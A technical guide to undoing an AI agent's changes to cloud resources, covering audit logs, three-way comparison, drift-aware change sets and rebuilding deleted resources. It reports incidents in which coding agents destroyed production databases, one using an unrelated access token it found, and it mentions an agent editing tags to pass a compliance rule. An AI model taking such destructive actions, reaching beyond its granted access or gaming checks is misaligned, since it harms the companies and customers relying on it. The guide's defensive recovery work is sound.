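A configuration item reflects every change to the resource since the previous item, so the operator should check all the successful changes between the two, not just the one closest in time. If the agent made all of them, the whole difference between the items is the agent's work. If a colleague also made one, the operator has to use the requests in the log to separate the colleague's change from the agent's.

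For a single resource, the AWS console saves some of this work. In AWSInsider's walk-through, the resource's timeline lists CloudTrail events alongside configuration changes and links to each event's details.

Google's asset records don't identify the caller either, so the operator has to use the asset's name and the start of the copy's window to find the matching entry in the audit log. If the inventory synchronises a service every seven hours, the agent may have made the call several hours before the window starts.

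#### When an agent uses a person's credentials

If the colleague had lent the agent an access key, CloudTrail would list the removal of port 5432 and the addition of port 8443 under the same name. An operator who reversed everything under that name would close a port that the colleague had opened on purpose, while one who assumed that the colleague had made both changes, and so left them alone, would leave the database unreachable.

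Azure's `clientType` can distinguish the colleague's change from the agent's if the colleague used the portal and the agent used a command-line tool. If both used the same tool on the same laptop, the provider's log may not distinguish them. The best evidence is then the agent's own log of its tool calls, if the company keeps one. AWS returns a request ID with each response and CloudTrail stores the same ID, so the company can match the agent's calls to CloudTrail events exactly if the agent's log includes the responses.

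Separate credentials don't identify all of an agent's changes. If an agent starts a deployment pipeline, the resulting changes appear under the pipeline's identity. The operator has to find the call that started the pipeline and treat that run's changes as the agent's.

### The three-way comparison

To reverse the agent's changes and keep everyone else's, the operator compares three versions of each setting:

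- B is the value before the agent's change.
- A is the value after the agent's change.
- C is the current value.

The configuration history supplies the setting's value before the agent's change (B) and after it (A). The current value (C) should come from the provider's ordinary read call, because the newest record in the history may be out of date.

For a setting with a single value, such as a machine's size, the current value decides what to do:

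| Current value | What has happened | Action |
|---|---|---|
| C equals A | nobody has changed it since the agent | restore B |
| C equals B | someone has already restored it | none |
| C equals neither | someone has chosen another value | ask a person |

For example, if the agent shrank a virtual machine from 4 processors to 2 and a colleague has since given it 8, a script that restored 4 would halve its capacity.

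A weakness of the rule is that C can equal A because someone wants it to. After the agent closed port 5432, for example, the database team might have moved its connections to a private route and wanted the port to stay closed. The settings would look the same if the closed port were a problem that nobody had noticed. If the agent made the change days ago, it is worth asking the resource's owner before restoring anything.

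#### Sets of rules

A firewall group contains a set of rules, and people can change one rule without touching the others. Treating the whole set as a single value would produce a conflict whenever a colleague added anything. The operator can instead start from the current set and reverse only the agent's additions and removals:

result = C + (rules in B but not in A) − (rules in A but not in B)

In the session, B contains ports 443 and 5432, A contains only 443, and C contains 443 and 8443. The only rule in B but not in A is the one for 5432, and A has no rule that B lacks. The operator therefore adds 5432 to the current set and removes nothing:

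| Version of the group | 443 | 5432 | 8443 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, before the agent | open | open | closed |
| A, after the agent | open | closed | closed |
| C, now | open | closed | open |
| Restoring B outright | open | open | closed |
| Three-way comparison | open | open | open |

Each item in these sets has to be a whole rule, including its protocol, ports and source. Suppose the agent had left port 5432 open but changed its allowed source from the internal network to the whole internet. Comparing only port numbers would miss this change, but comparing whole rules would show that the internal network rule needs to be added back and the internet rule removed.

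The formula always produces a result, even when a person should decide. If a colleague had since narrowed the agent's internet-wide rule to a partner's network, the agent's exact rule would no longer be in C. The formula would add back the internal rule and keep the partner's rule, which may not be what the colleague intended. A script should therefore report a conflict if a rule that the agent added is missing from C, or if a rule that it removed is already back.

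Access policies work the same way once the operator has split them into parts. Each part is a role, a member and any condition taken together in a Google policy, or one statement in an AWS bucket policy. If the agent and a colleague both edited the same statement, a person has to combine their edits.

Order matters in some lists. Each rule in an Azure network security group has a priority number, and two rules for the same direction of traffic can't have the same one. If a colleague has since given the deleted rule's number to another rule, someone has to choose a new number, and that can change which rule takes effect.

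#### When people and the agent take turns

A single comparison goes wrong if a colleague made a change between two of the agent's. Suppose the firewall group went through these steps:

1. The group allows 443 and 5432.
2. The agent removes 5432.
3. A colleague adds 8443.
4. The agent adds 22, the usual port for remote logins.

If the operator used the first state as B and the last as A, the colleague's rule would look like one of the agent's additions. The formula would remove 8443 along with 22.

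The operator should instead reverse the agent's changes one at a time, starting with the latest, by comparing the states immediately before and after each one. Reversing step 4 removes port 22 and leaves 443 and 8443. Reversing step 2 then adds 5432, leaving the group with 443, 5432 and 8443. This requires a record of the group's state between the agent's changes, which AWS Config may not have if the changes came in quick succession. In that case, the operator can work out the missing state from the requests in the audit log.

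### From a record to a request

A provider won't usually accept a stored record as a request to update a resource. The record describes everything the provider returned about the resource, while the request should contain only what the caller wants to set. Five kinds of value need attention:

| Kind of value | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Azure's `provisioningState`, creation times | leave it out |
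| Generated identifier | the ID of a removed firewall rule | leave it out and accept a new one |
| Default | a setting that the provider filled in | leave it out unless the agent changed it |
| Hidden | a database password | get it from the company's password store |
| Fixed at creation | the name of a storage bucket | rebuild the resource |

A new identifier can break things that depended on the old one. A script that refers to a firewall rule by its old ID will fail after the repair, even though the new rule allows the same traffic.

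Hidden values are most dangerous when a request replaces all of a resource's settings. Leaving out a password might clear it or cause an error, depending on the service. A request that updates only the changed setting avoids the problem.

Providers don't allow some settings to be changed after a resource is created. If one of these settings differs between B and C, the agent or someone else has replaced the resource, and the operator has to rebuild it to restore the old value.

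#### Restoring the firewall rule

In the last configuration item from before the agent's change, the rule for port 5432 has its source under `ipRanges`, as the plain text `10.0.0.0/16`. The call that adds a rule expects `IpRanges`, with each address range in an object under the name `CidrIp`. After that conversion, the call is:

```
aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress \
    --group-id sg-0a1b2c3d4e5f60718 \
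    --ip-permissions '[{"IpProtocol": "tcp",
                        "FromPort": 5432, "ToPort": 5432,
                        "IpRanges": [{"CidrIp": "10.0.0.0/16",
                                      "Description": "Database access"}]}]'
```

The description is invented here. The operator would take the real one from the audit log, if the rule had one.

The call adds one rule and doesn't affect the others, so the operator doesn't have to resend the rule for 8443 to keep it. If someone has already restored the database rule, AWS returns a duplicate error and doesn't change the group.

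#### Restoring the bucket policy

A bucket policy takes more care to restore, because the call that sets it replaces the whole policy. Suppose the AWS bucket `shop-images` had a policy with two statements, one for the web service and one for the editors, and the agent replaced it with a policy that has only the web service's statement.

The operator first saves the current policy:

```
aws s3api get-bucket-policy --bucket shop-images \
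    --query Policy --output text > current.json
```

This file is C. B comes from the last configuration item recorded before the agent's change. AWS Config puts a bucket's policy in `supplementaryConfiguration`, under `BucketPolicy`, as a JSON string inside another JSON string, so a program has to decode it twice. A can come from the agent's request in CloudTrail, which contains the complete new policy.

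If nobody else has changed the policy, the result of the comparison is the old policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {"Sid": "WebRead", "Effect": "Allow",
     "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/web"},
     "Action": "s3:GetObject",
     "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-images/*"},
    {"Sid": "EditorsWrite", "Effect": "Allow",
     "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/editors"},
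     "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
     "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-images/*"}
  ]
}
```

The operator saves this as `restored.json` and sends it:

```
aws s3api put-bucket-policy --bucket shop-images \
    --policy file://restored.json
```

If a colleague had added a statement after the agent's change, `restored.json` would need that statement too. AWS doesn't check that the policy still matches `current.json`, so the operator should read the live policy again just before sending the new one. AWS rejects a policy that names a deleted role, so if the agent had also deleted the editors' role, the operator would have to recreate it first.

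On Google Cloud, the operator can add back the editors' binding without replacing the rest of the policy:

```
gcloud storage buckets add-iam-policy-binding gs://shop-images \
    --member=group:editors@example.com \
    --role=roles/storage.objectAdmin
```

If the operator replaces a whole Google policy instead, the request should include the current policy's `etag`, a code that changes with every edit. Google then rejects the request if someone has edited the policy in the meantime. A policy from the history may contain an old `etag`, which the operator has to replace with the current one.

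### Tools for applying old settings

Using calls specific to each resource type is manageable for four changes, but an agent may have changed hundreds of resources of many types. Some tools offer one format for all of them, but only some of these tools can work from a past state.

#### AWS Cloud Control

Cloud Control is an AWS interface that uses the same update command for many resource types. The caller sends a list of operations in a format called JSON Patch. One operation, `test`, checks that a property has a certain value without changing anything.

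AWS gives an example for a log group, which stores messages from programs. The first edit tests that the group keeps messages for 3,653 days, and the second changes this to 180 days. If the test fails, the whole request fails and Cloud Control changes nothing.

This enforces the rule that C must equal A. Suppose an agent cut the memory of a function from 512 MB to 128 MB. The undo tests for the agent's value and then restores the old one:

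```
aws cloudcontrol update-resource \
    --type-name AWS::Lambda::Function \
    --identifier resize-images \
    --patch-document '[
      {"op": "test",    "path": "/MemorySize", "value": 128},
      {"op": "replace", "path": "/MemorySize", "value": 512}
    ]'
```

If a colleague had already raised the memory to 1,024 MB, the request would fail and the operator could ask what the function needs. There is still a small risk that someone changes the resource after Cloud Control reads it but before it makes the update.

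The operator supplies the values, so they can come from any past record. But the property names come from the resource type's schema and may not match those in a configuration item. Lists are also awkward because JSON Patch identifies an existing entry by its position, which can change when someone edits the list. For firewall rules, the call specific to them is easier to use.

If an update fails partway, Cloud Control doesn't return the resource to its previous state. AWS also strongly advises against using Cloud Control on resources that belong to a CloudFormation stack.

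#### CloudFormation

When someone changes a stack's resource outside CloudFormation, the resource no longer matches its template. This mismatch is called *drift*. A *change set* previews what an update would do to the stack, but a standard one compares only the old and new templates. If an agent has changed a live resource but not the template, a standard change set therefore shows nothing to fix.

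AWS (2025) introduced *drift-aware* change sets that November. They compare the resource's actual state with the template from the last deployment and the template for the next one. An operator can create one without changing the template:

```
aws cloudformation create-change-set \
    --stack-name web-shop \
    --change-set-name undo-agent \
    --use-previous-template \
    --deployment-mode REVERT_DRIFT
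```

This three-way comparison targets the template, but an undo needs to target the resource's state before the agent's change. Legitimate changes that people made outside CloudFormation also count as drift. In an example from AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets*, a developer manually adds a rule for port 22 to a security group, and the change set removes it.

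Suppose the template in the session listed ports 443 and 5432. Reverting the drift would reopen 5432 and delete the colleague's rule for 8443, as restoring B would. The operator can keep that rule by adding 8443 to the template first. The change set should then show only one addition, the rule for 5432.

The change set also covers the whole stack, so it can revert emergency fixes to resources that the agent never touched. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* describes several cases in which it won't undo an agent's change:

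- It compares passwords and other hidden values with the last deployment, not with the live value, so it won't notice that an agent changed one.
- It doesn't remove tags that the template doesn't mention, so a tag that an agent added stays in place.
- It can't reconcile settings that AWS fixes at creation.
- It leaves alone values that another AWS service manages, such as the number of machines in a group that scales automatically.
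- For 27 listed resource types, and for any type without drift detection, it compares only the templates.

The change set's details include a field called `ResourceDriftIgnoredProperties`, which lists the properties the change set won't revert and why. The operator should read this before assuming that the stack is back to normal. If the deployment fails, CloudFormation returns the resources to their actual state from just before the deployment, so the agent's changes remain but the failed repair hasn't made things worse.

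#### Google's converters to Terraform

Google has two tools that turn resources into Terraform files, and only one appears able to use past settings.

The supported tool is a beta command, `gcloud beta resource-config bulk-export`. According to Google Cloud, it exports the resources in a project, folder or organisation and can limit the export to types such as firewall rules and virtual machines. The caller has to request Terraform format because Google Cloud lists the default as a format for Kubernetes, a system for running containers. The command can't export some resource types that Terraform supports.

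The related tool `config-connector` accepts a file from Cloud Asset Inventory as input, but an operator probably can't use last week's export to get last week's settings. In an example from Google Cloud, the input contains only a resource's name and type, yet the tool produces a configuration for it. The tool apparently uses the file to identify resources and reads their settings live. If so, the files it produces from an old export would contain the agent's changes.

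The other tool, `cai2hcl`, is named for Cloud Asset Inventory and HCL, Terraform's language. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Add TGC conversion* builds the Terraform configuration from the settings in the asset record, so a copy of the record from before the agent's change should produce a configuration with the old settings.

The copy must include those settings, so the operator needs one exported with the `RESOURCE` content type. The sample converter skips assets that lack settings without reporting an error, so the operator might get an empty file.

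According to pkg.go.dev's *cai2hcl* (2024), the June 2024 version could produce only virtual machines, projects and four load-balancing types. It could not produce firewall rules, storage buckets or DNS records, so it would have handled only one of the session's four changes. Google now prefers to generate converters automatically, and current versions probably cover more, but Google calls its method for adding resource types experimental and not officially supported.

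Google tests each converter by turning a real resource's asset record into Terraform, back into an asset record and into Terraform again. The test passes if every field in the original configuration appears in the converted one, and if both converted versions have the same fields. Neither condition requires the values to be right. Developers can also mark a field as missing from the inventory, which means the record can't supply it. An operator should compare the output with the old record and run `terraform plan`, which previews changes, before applying anything.

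#### Azure template export

Azure can export resources as templates in two ways, which Microsoft compares:

| | Export from resources | Save from deployment history |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | the current ones, including later manual changes | those in the template someone deployed |
| Scope | resources that the operator chooses | everything in that deployment |
| Ready to deploy? | usually needs editing | yes |

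A template exported after an agent has changed a machine contains the agent's settings. The operator can still use it to restore the old size by replacing the new size with `previousValue` from the change record and deploying the edited template. If only the size needs restoring, though, `az vm resize` is simpler and less likely to change something else.

The deployment history contains a resource's actual earlier settings if the company deployed the resource from a template and nobody changed it by hand afterwards. If the agent deployed a template, that template is in the history too, so the operator needs the one before it. Deploying an old template also reverts other settings in it that colleagues have since changed.

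Microsoft warns that export isn't guaranteed to succeed and isn't a reliable way to create production templates. Some passwords may be missing from the exported template, and export fails for resource groups with more than 200 resources.

#### Which tools can use a past state

| Tool | Settings it works from |
|---|---|
| AWS Cloud Control | any values that the operator supplies |
| CloudFormation drift-aware change set | a template |
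| Google bulk export | apparently only the current settings |
| Google `cai2hcl` | the asset record, so probably past settings too |
| Azure export from resources | only the current settings |
| Azure deployment history | a template from a past deployment |

None of these tools makes the comparison with the agent's changes, so the operator has to make it first and give the tool the result.

### What AWS Config remediation does

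AWS Config's remediation feature works from rules that a customer sets for its resources, rather than from a record of their earlier settings. A rule might say, for example, that only certain ports may be open to the internet. When a resource breaks a rule, remediation runs a script on it, called an automation document.

As AWS describes the setup, the document can receive the resource's ID and values the customer set in advance, but not the resource's earlier configuration item. Remediation can therefore make a resource comply with a rule, but it doesn't by itself return the resource to its state before the agent's change.

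An example from AWS shows the difference. A rule compares the ports that a virtual machine exposes to the internet with a list in the machine's `AllowedPorts` tag. If one of the machine's security groups opens a port that isn't on the list, remediation detaches that group. If that is the machine's only group, remediation replaces it with a copy that lacks the forbidden rules and has a name starting with `QUARANTINED`.

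In the session, this rule wouldn't react to the agent's removal of port 5432, because closing a port doesn't violate it. It might react to the colleague's change if port 8443 were open to the internet and missing from the tag. An agent that could edit tags could make its own change compliant by adding the port to the list.

A customer could write an automation document that retrieves the earlier item with `GetResourceConfigHistory` and restores it. The document would still have to check who made the change and compare the three versions to avoid also reversing a colleague's work.

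Automatic remediation can interfere with a repair. AWS warns that it can run on a resource that someone has already fixed, because it relies on a periodic snapshot of which resources comply. AWS lets customers make an exception for a specific resource and rule, so an operator could keep one in place until the repair is finished and AWS Config has evaluated the resource again.

### The next Terraform run

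A successful repair may last only until the next deployment, when Terraform changes any live resources that don't match its files. Whether the repair lasts depends on whether the agent changed those files or only the live resources.

If the agent called the provider directly, the files still contain the old settings. The next Terraform run may then reopen port 5432 even if the operator does nothing, but it may also delete the colleague's rule for 8443, which isn't in the files. Terraform removes unlisted rules if the company defined the rules inside the security group's own block, but leaves them alone if each rule is a separate Terraform resource.

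If the agent edited the files and then ran Terraform, the files contain the agent's settings. If an operator restores the rule only through AWS's interface, the next run will remove it again. The operator also has to reverse the agent's edit in the files and keep any edits colleagues have made since. Version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files, can supply B and A for this comparison.

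CloudFormation can overwrite a repair in a similar way. In another of AWS's examples, a template gives a function 128 MB of memory, and an engineer raises it to 512 MB by hand during an outage. A developer who doesn't know this later changes the template to 256 MB. A standard change set wouldn't show that the deployment halves the live value, but a drift-aware one does. Putting 512 MB in the template preserves the repair, and CloudFormation then marks the function as matching the template without modifying it.

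The same approach protects an undo, whichever tool the company uses:

1. Pause scheduled deployments, so that none runs during the repair.
2. Restore the live settings with the result of the three-way comparison.
3. Put the same settings in the files or the template.
4. Preview the next deployment with `terraform plan` or a drift-aware change set.
5. Resume deployments once the preview shows no change to the repaired settings.

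For the firewall group, the files should list 443, 5432 and 8443. If the preview still shows Terraform removing 8443, the colleague's rule is missing from the files. If it shows Terraform removing 5432, the files still contain the agent's edit.

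## Rebuilding what an agent deleted

An operator needs a deleted resource's complete old settings to rebuild it. If the agent had only changed a setting, the operator could correct that setting and leave the rest as they are.

Even if the configuration history includes every setting, the provider creates a new resource rather than restoring the deleted one. The new resource often has a different identifier, and a new database has no rows.

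### What each service holds after a deletion

For a resource type that the service supports, the operator can expect to find:

| Service | Record of the deletion | Last full settings |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Config | an item with the status `ResourceDeleted` | in an earlier item |
| Google Cloud Asset Inventory | a record with `deleted` set to true | in an earlier copy |
| Azure change records | a record with the change type `Delete` and no properties | none |

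On AWS, the newest configuration item for a deleted resource is normally the one that records the deletion. It should contain no settings, because AWS Config had nothing left to read. The operator has to use an earlier item, recorded while the resource still existed.

The item just before the deletion can also be misleading, because AWS won't delete some resources until the caller has removed parts of them. An agent that deletes a role through the API, for example, must first remove the role's permissions. If AWS Config reads the role between those two steps, the last item before the deletion shows a role with no permissions. The last item from before the agent's first call on that resource is safer to use.

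In the invented session, a `RESOURCE` query of Google Cloud's asset history for the hour around 14:00 should return a copy of the DNS record with its address, followed by an entry marked as deleted. The format includes an `asset` field in deletion entries too, but its definition doesn't specify how much the field contains after a deletion, so the earlier copy is the one to rebuild from.

On Azure, the history can still provide a list of what is missing. This query, adapted from one of Microsoft's samples, finds everything that anyone deleted from a resource group called `shop-prod`:

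```
resourcechanges
| where resourceGroup == "shop-prod"
| extend changed = todatetime(properties.changeAttributes.timestamp)
| extend resource = tostring(properties.targetResourceId)
| extend changeType = tostring(properties.changeType)
| where changeType == "Delete"
| order by changed asc
| project changed, resource
```

The operator then has to find the settings elsewhere, such as in a template from the deployment history. Older change records can supply some of them. If someone resized a machine four days before an agent deleted it, the record of the resize still contains the machine's final size. The change records don't include settings that nobody touched in the last 14 days.

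### Choosing the order

Suppose an agent on AWS deletes a small web service made up of a virtual network, a subnet (a section of that network), a firewall group, a virtual machine and the DNS record that points to the machine. The operator has to recreate these in a particular order, because the request for a machine has to specify an existing subnet.

The rebuild goes like this:

1. List the deleted resources from the audit log and the deletion records.
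2. Retrieve each one's full settings from before the agent's first call.
3. Note which other deleted resources those settings name, and put them earlier in the order.
4. Create the resources, writing down each new identifier beside the old one.
5. In each later request, replace the old identifiers with the new ones.
6. Search the resources that survived for old identifiers, and update those too.

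With invented and shortened identifiers, the operator's list might look like this:

| Order | Resource | What it needs | Old ID | New ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | virtual network | nothing | `vpc-a1` | `vpc-b1` |
| 2 | subnet | the network | `subnet-a2` | `subnet-b2` |
| 3 | firewall group | the network | `sg-a3` | `sg-b3` |
| 4 | virtual machine | the subnet and the group | `i-a4` | `i-b4` |
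| 5 | DNS record | the machine's address | none | none |

The machine's old configuration item names `subnet-a2` and `sg-a3`. A request that copied them would fail, because neither exists any more.

Copying the DNS record is more dangerous because the request would succeed. Unless the company had reserved the old IP address and still holds it, the new machine gets a different one. The copied record would then send visitors to the old address, which may now belong to another customer.

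AWS Config's recorded relationships help with step 3, but they aren't enough to determine the order, because a machine and its firewall group can each list the other. The order depends on which creation request has to refer to the other resource. Creating a machine requires specifying an existing group, so the group comes first. The relationships should also come from records made before the teardown, because records made during it may be missing links to resources the agent had already deleted.

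Sometimes two resources refer to each other. For example, two firewall groups might each allow traffic from the other, so the operator can't recreate either one first with all its rules. The operator can instead create both groups without those rules and add the rules afterwards.

On Google Cloud, a relationship query can retrieve one kind of link, such as `INSTANCE_TO_INSTANCEGROUP`, which connects a machine to its group. The query returns an error if any asset in the batch belongs to a type without relationship support, so customers need to separate those assets from the list of deleted ones first. Customers without access to relationship data can usually work out the rebuilding order from the resources referenced in the settings.

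Terraform and CloudFormation use their own files to work out the order in which to rebuild resources. A company with complete files can let the tool rebuild them and use the configuration history only for settings that people changed outside those files.

### A role with its old name and a new identity

A resource can look fully restored and still not work. An AWS role, for example, has an internal identifier, beginning with `AROA`, as well as a name. When someone saves a bucket policy that names a role, AWS stores the role's identifier. This prevents any role later created with the same name from inheriting the old role's access, even if it is a legitimate replacement.

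Take the bucket `shop-images` again, whose policy lets the role `editors` manage its files. Suppose an agent deletes the role and leaves the bucket alone. The statement in the live policy now shows an identifier where the role's name used to be:

```json
{"Sid": "EditorsWrite", "Effect": "Allow",
 "Principal": {"AWS": "AROAEXAMPLEOLDROLE01"},
 "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
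 "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-images/*"}
```

The operator finds the role's last item from before the agent's first call. It contains the trust policy, which determines who may use the role, and the role's permissions. From these, the operator recreates it:

```
aws iam create-role --role-name editors \
    --assume-role-policy-document file://trust.json
aws iam attach-role-policy --role-name editors \
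    --policy-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/edit-site
```

The new role has the same full name as the old one, `arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/editors`, but a different identifier, such as `AROAEXAMPLENEWROLE02`. The bucket's statement still refers to the old identifier. If the editors' access depended on that statement, they still can't open the files, even though the role looks the same in the console.

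Saving the bucket policy again with the role's full name in the statement repairs it, because AWS looks up the name again and stores the new identifier. The text can be identical to the policy that AWS Config recorded before the deletion, as long as nobody has changed the policy since.

Encryption key policies and other roles' trust policies can refer to the deleted role in the same way. The operator can look for these references by searching a recent configuration snapshot for both the old identifier and the role's full name, because AWS Config may have recorded a policy before the deletion, when the policy still showed the name. Policies that let someone manage the role need no repair, because AWS matches them against the role's full name.

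### Checking which operations have a way back

Researchers studied these problems before companies gave cloud credentials to AI agents. *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) describes a prototype that checks whether an administrator will be able to undo an operation on AWS and can warn them before an irreversible call.

The prototype uses a model of AWS in which each operation has conditions and possible effects. For example, a disk volume must be available before it can be deleted, and the operation leaves it either deleted or in an unrecoverable failed state. The model covers seven kinds of resource, including virtual machines, disks, firewall groups and tags.

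For each operation, the check has four steps:

1. Take a state in which someone could run the operation.
2. Work out every state that the operation could lead to.
3. For each of those, ask a planner to find a series of operations that leads back. A planner is a program that searches for a route from a starting state to a goal.
4. If the planner finds no route from one of them, report that the operation can't be undone.

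There are infinitely many possible starting states, so the method derives a smaller set from the model that is sufficient for the check.

The test would rule out many everyday operations if it were applied strictly. Weber and colleagues point out that starting a virtual machine doesn't fully reverse stopping it, because the machine may come back with a different address. Identifiers and creation times can't be restored either. The administrator therefore lists the properties that matter, and the check ignores the rest. Someone who reverses a change in the number of web servers can leave out their creation times. In the `editors` example, the list would have to include the role's identifier, because the bucket policy depends on it.

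Deleting a disk fails the check however short the list is, because no operation can restore the disk. The prototype instead uses a *pseudo-delete*, which keeps the disk and its contents until the administrator confirms the whole set of changes.

With this replacement, the prototype checked a model of 35 actions by solving 1,330 planning problems in 11.0 seconds. Weber and colleagues also confirmed that they could undo their own routine tasks, such as expanding a disk and adding a second database server. The same kind of planner produces the repair, with alternative steps in case one fails. The team's practical cases needed at most 20 steps, and a 10-step plan took about 145 seconds to carry out.

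These results depend on what the model leaves out. For the main test, the researchers removed unrecoverable errors from the model, although real cloud calls can fail that way. For firewall groups, it lists only creation and deletion, not changes to individual rules, so the researchers couldn't have used it to assess the agent's removal of port 5432. It also doesn't capture what is inside a resource, which they left to future work.

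*NaSh* (2025), a later paper about a command line run by a language model, proposes that providers supply the missing information themselves. Every API response would include an "undo context" with the deadline for reversing the call and the information needed to do so. A service that calls several others would pass on the earliest of their deadlines. The paper also notes that a cloud provider might let a customer undo an action but not the payment for it.

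### Settings without contents

A database, disk or storage bucket that an operator recreates from its old settings works but is empty. The contents have to come from somewhere else:

- a backup that the agent's call didn't delete
- a grace period, during which the provider hides the resource but keeps its data
- a copy that only the provider's staff can reach

The settings may show that daily backups were on, but that doesn't prove a backup still exists. Some providers delete a resource's backups along with the resource, as two companies discovered in 2026.

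#### DataTalks.Club

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, destroyed the servers and database behind DataTalks.Club's course platform. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the platform's owner, alexeyondata, describes in detail what went wrong.

The owner was adding a new website to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. Claude had advised keeping them separate, but the owner wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month by sharing a network. The owner had just changed computers and left behind Terraform's state file, which lists the resources it manages. Without that file, Terraform treated the platform as missing and started creating duplicates.

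The owner stopped the run and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, then copied the old state file across for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one and ran `terraform destroy`. Terraform deleted the real platform because the old file listed it.

The network, container cluster, load balancers and the machine used for administrator access were mostly settings, and the owner rebuilt them fairly quickly with Terraform. But the database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and its automated snapshots had disappeared with it. The AWS console still listed the event for that morning's 2:00 backup, but the owner couldn't open the backup.

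AWS support found a snapshot that wasn't visible in the owner's console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The owner created a new database from it and found 1,943,200 rows in one table.

While waiting, the owner had also created an empty database to prepare for the restore. The final database came from the snapshot, so the owner had to delete the empty one without confusing the two. In a rebuild, finding out where the contents will come from before creating a database can avoid this extra step.

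The account doesn't mention AWS Config, so what follows is inference. If AWS Config had been recording, it could have supplied the settings of the database, network, cluster and load balancers, but none of the students' work. Terraform's files already contained most of those settings. AWS Config might have been more useful an hour earlier, because its configuration items include creation times, which would have distinguished that evening's duplicates from the older platform.

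The owner now keeps backups outside Terraform and tests one every night. One program creates a database from the latest backup, and another counts the rows in a table. The copy then stays available in case the main database fails.

#### PocketOS

Two months later, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took one call and nine seconds.

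The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at the hosting provider Railway. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

Railway gave customers 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but not one made through its API. A Railway employee had explained the difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), writing that API deletions were immediate and permanent. That support thread was about a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion.

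The volume's backups disappeared at the same time. PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment company Stripe still had records of some recent customers and kept billing them, although their accounts were missing from the restored database, just as the bucket policy still pointed to a deleted role.

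Crane wrote this account before Railway found the data. Abdelwahab later reported for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company had recovered the whole database. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups. The API call had also deleted the volume's backup entries, so the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

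In both cases, the customer could see no recent backup, but the provider still had the data. Someone who loses a database should therefore contact the provider at once, even if the console shows nothing to restore. Customers still need separate backups, because the provider may not be able to confirm quickly that the data is recoverable. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

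Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) extended the 48-hour period to deletions through the API. This is close to a pseudo-delete, except that the deletion becomes final when the period ends rather than when someone confirms it. Two days can be too short to notice a deletion. The agent deleted the PocketOS volume on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour period would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before a company that closes at weekends would have noticed.

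Configuration history would probably have helped PocketOS very little. A record like AWS Config's could have supplied the volume's size and the name of the service that used it, which is enough to create an empty disk but not to recover the bookings.

#### Amazon's Kiro

The evidence about a 13-hour outage at Amazon in December 2025 is thinner, because the company disputes the published account. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. According to that report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment".

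Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and called the newspaper's claim of a second such event "entirely false". In a statement that The Decoder (2026) published, AWS said the affected region was in mainland China and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

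Amazon disputes the cause and the scale in its reply, but doesn't describe what was deleted or how engineers restored the service. It does say the event didn't affect its storage or database services. If the lost environment consisted mainly of settings, a configuration history could have supplied much of what the engineers needed to rebuild it, though this is an inference from a disputed report. The history of the misconfigured role might also have shown when the role gained the permissions that caused the problem.

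#### Incidents without data loss

None of these accounts clearly describes an agent that changed settings but left the data intact, which is where configuration history should help most. Amazon said in a later reply about outages on its shopping site that one recent incident had involved AI tools but that its cause was unrelated to AI. Content was again lost in a newer case, in which an agent with access to a production server erased a finished season of a TV show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

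Published incidents are a poor guide to how often agents damage settings but not data. A company that loses its customers' data has to explain the loss publicly, while an operator who reopens a firewall port after ten minutes has little reason to write about it.

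## Saving the state just before an agent acts

A company can have a program save a copy of a resource's settings immediately before an agent changes them, rather than rely on background recording. The copy will be only seconds old when the change takes effect.

This program, a *wrapper*, sits between the agent and the cloud provider. The wrapper holds the cloud credentials, and the agent sends its requests to the wrapper. Each change then takes five steps:

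1. The wrapper works out which resources the request will change.
2. It reads their current settings with the provider's ordinary read calls.
3. It saves the result where the agent can't alter or delete it. If the save fails, it refuses the request.
4. It sends the request to the provider.
5. Once the change has finished, it reads the settings again and saves them with the provider's response.

The two copies supply the before and after values for the three-way comparison. For the four changes in the invented session, the reads on AWS would be:

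| Change | Command to run first | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a firewall rule | `describe-security-groups` | all the group's rules |
| Overwriting a bucket policy | `get-bucket-policy` | the complete policy |
| Shrinking a virtual machine | `describe-instances` | the machine's type |
| Deleting a DNS record | `list-resource-record-sets` | the record's address and time to live |

The wrapper has to distinguish between a missing policy and one it can't read. If a bucket has no policy, AWS returns the error `NoSuchBucketPolicy`. The wrapper should record that there was no policy, because undoing the agent's change then means deleting the new one. If AWS denies access to the policy, the wrapper can't save the state the agent is about to change and should refuse the request.

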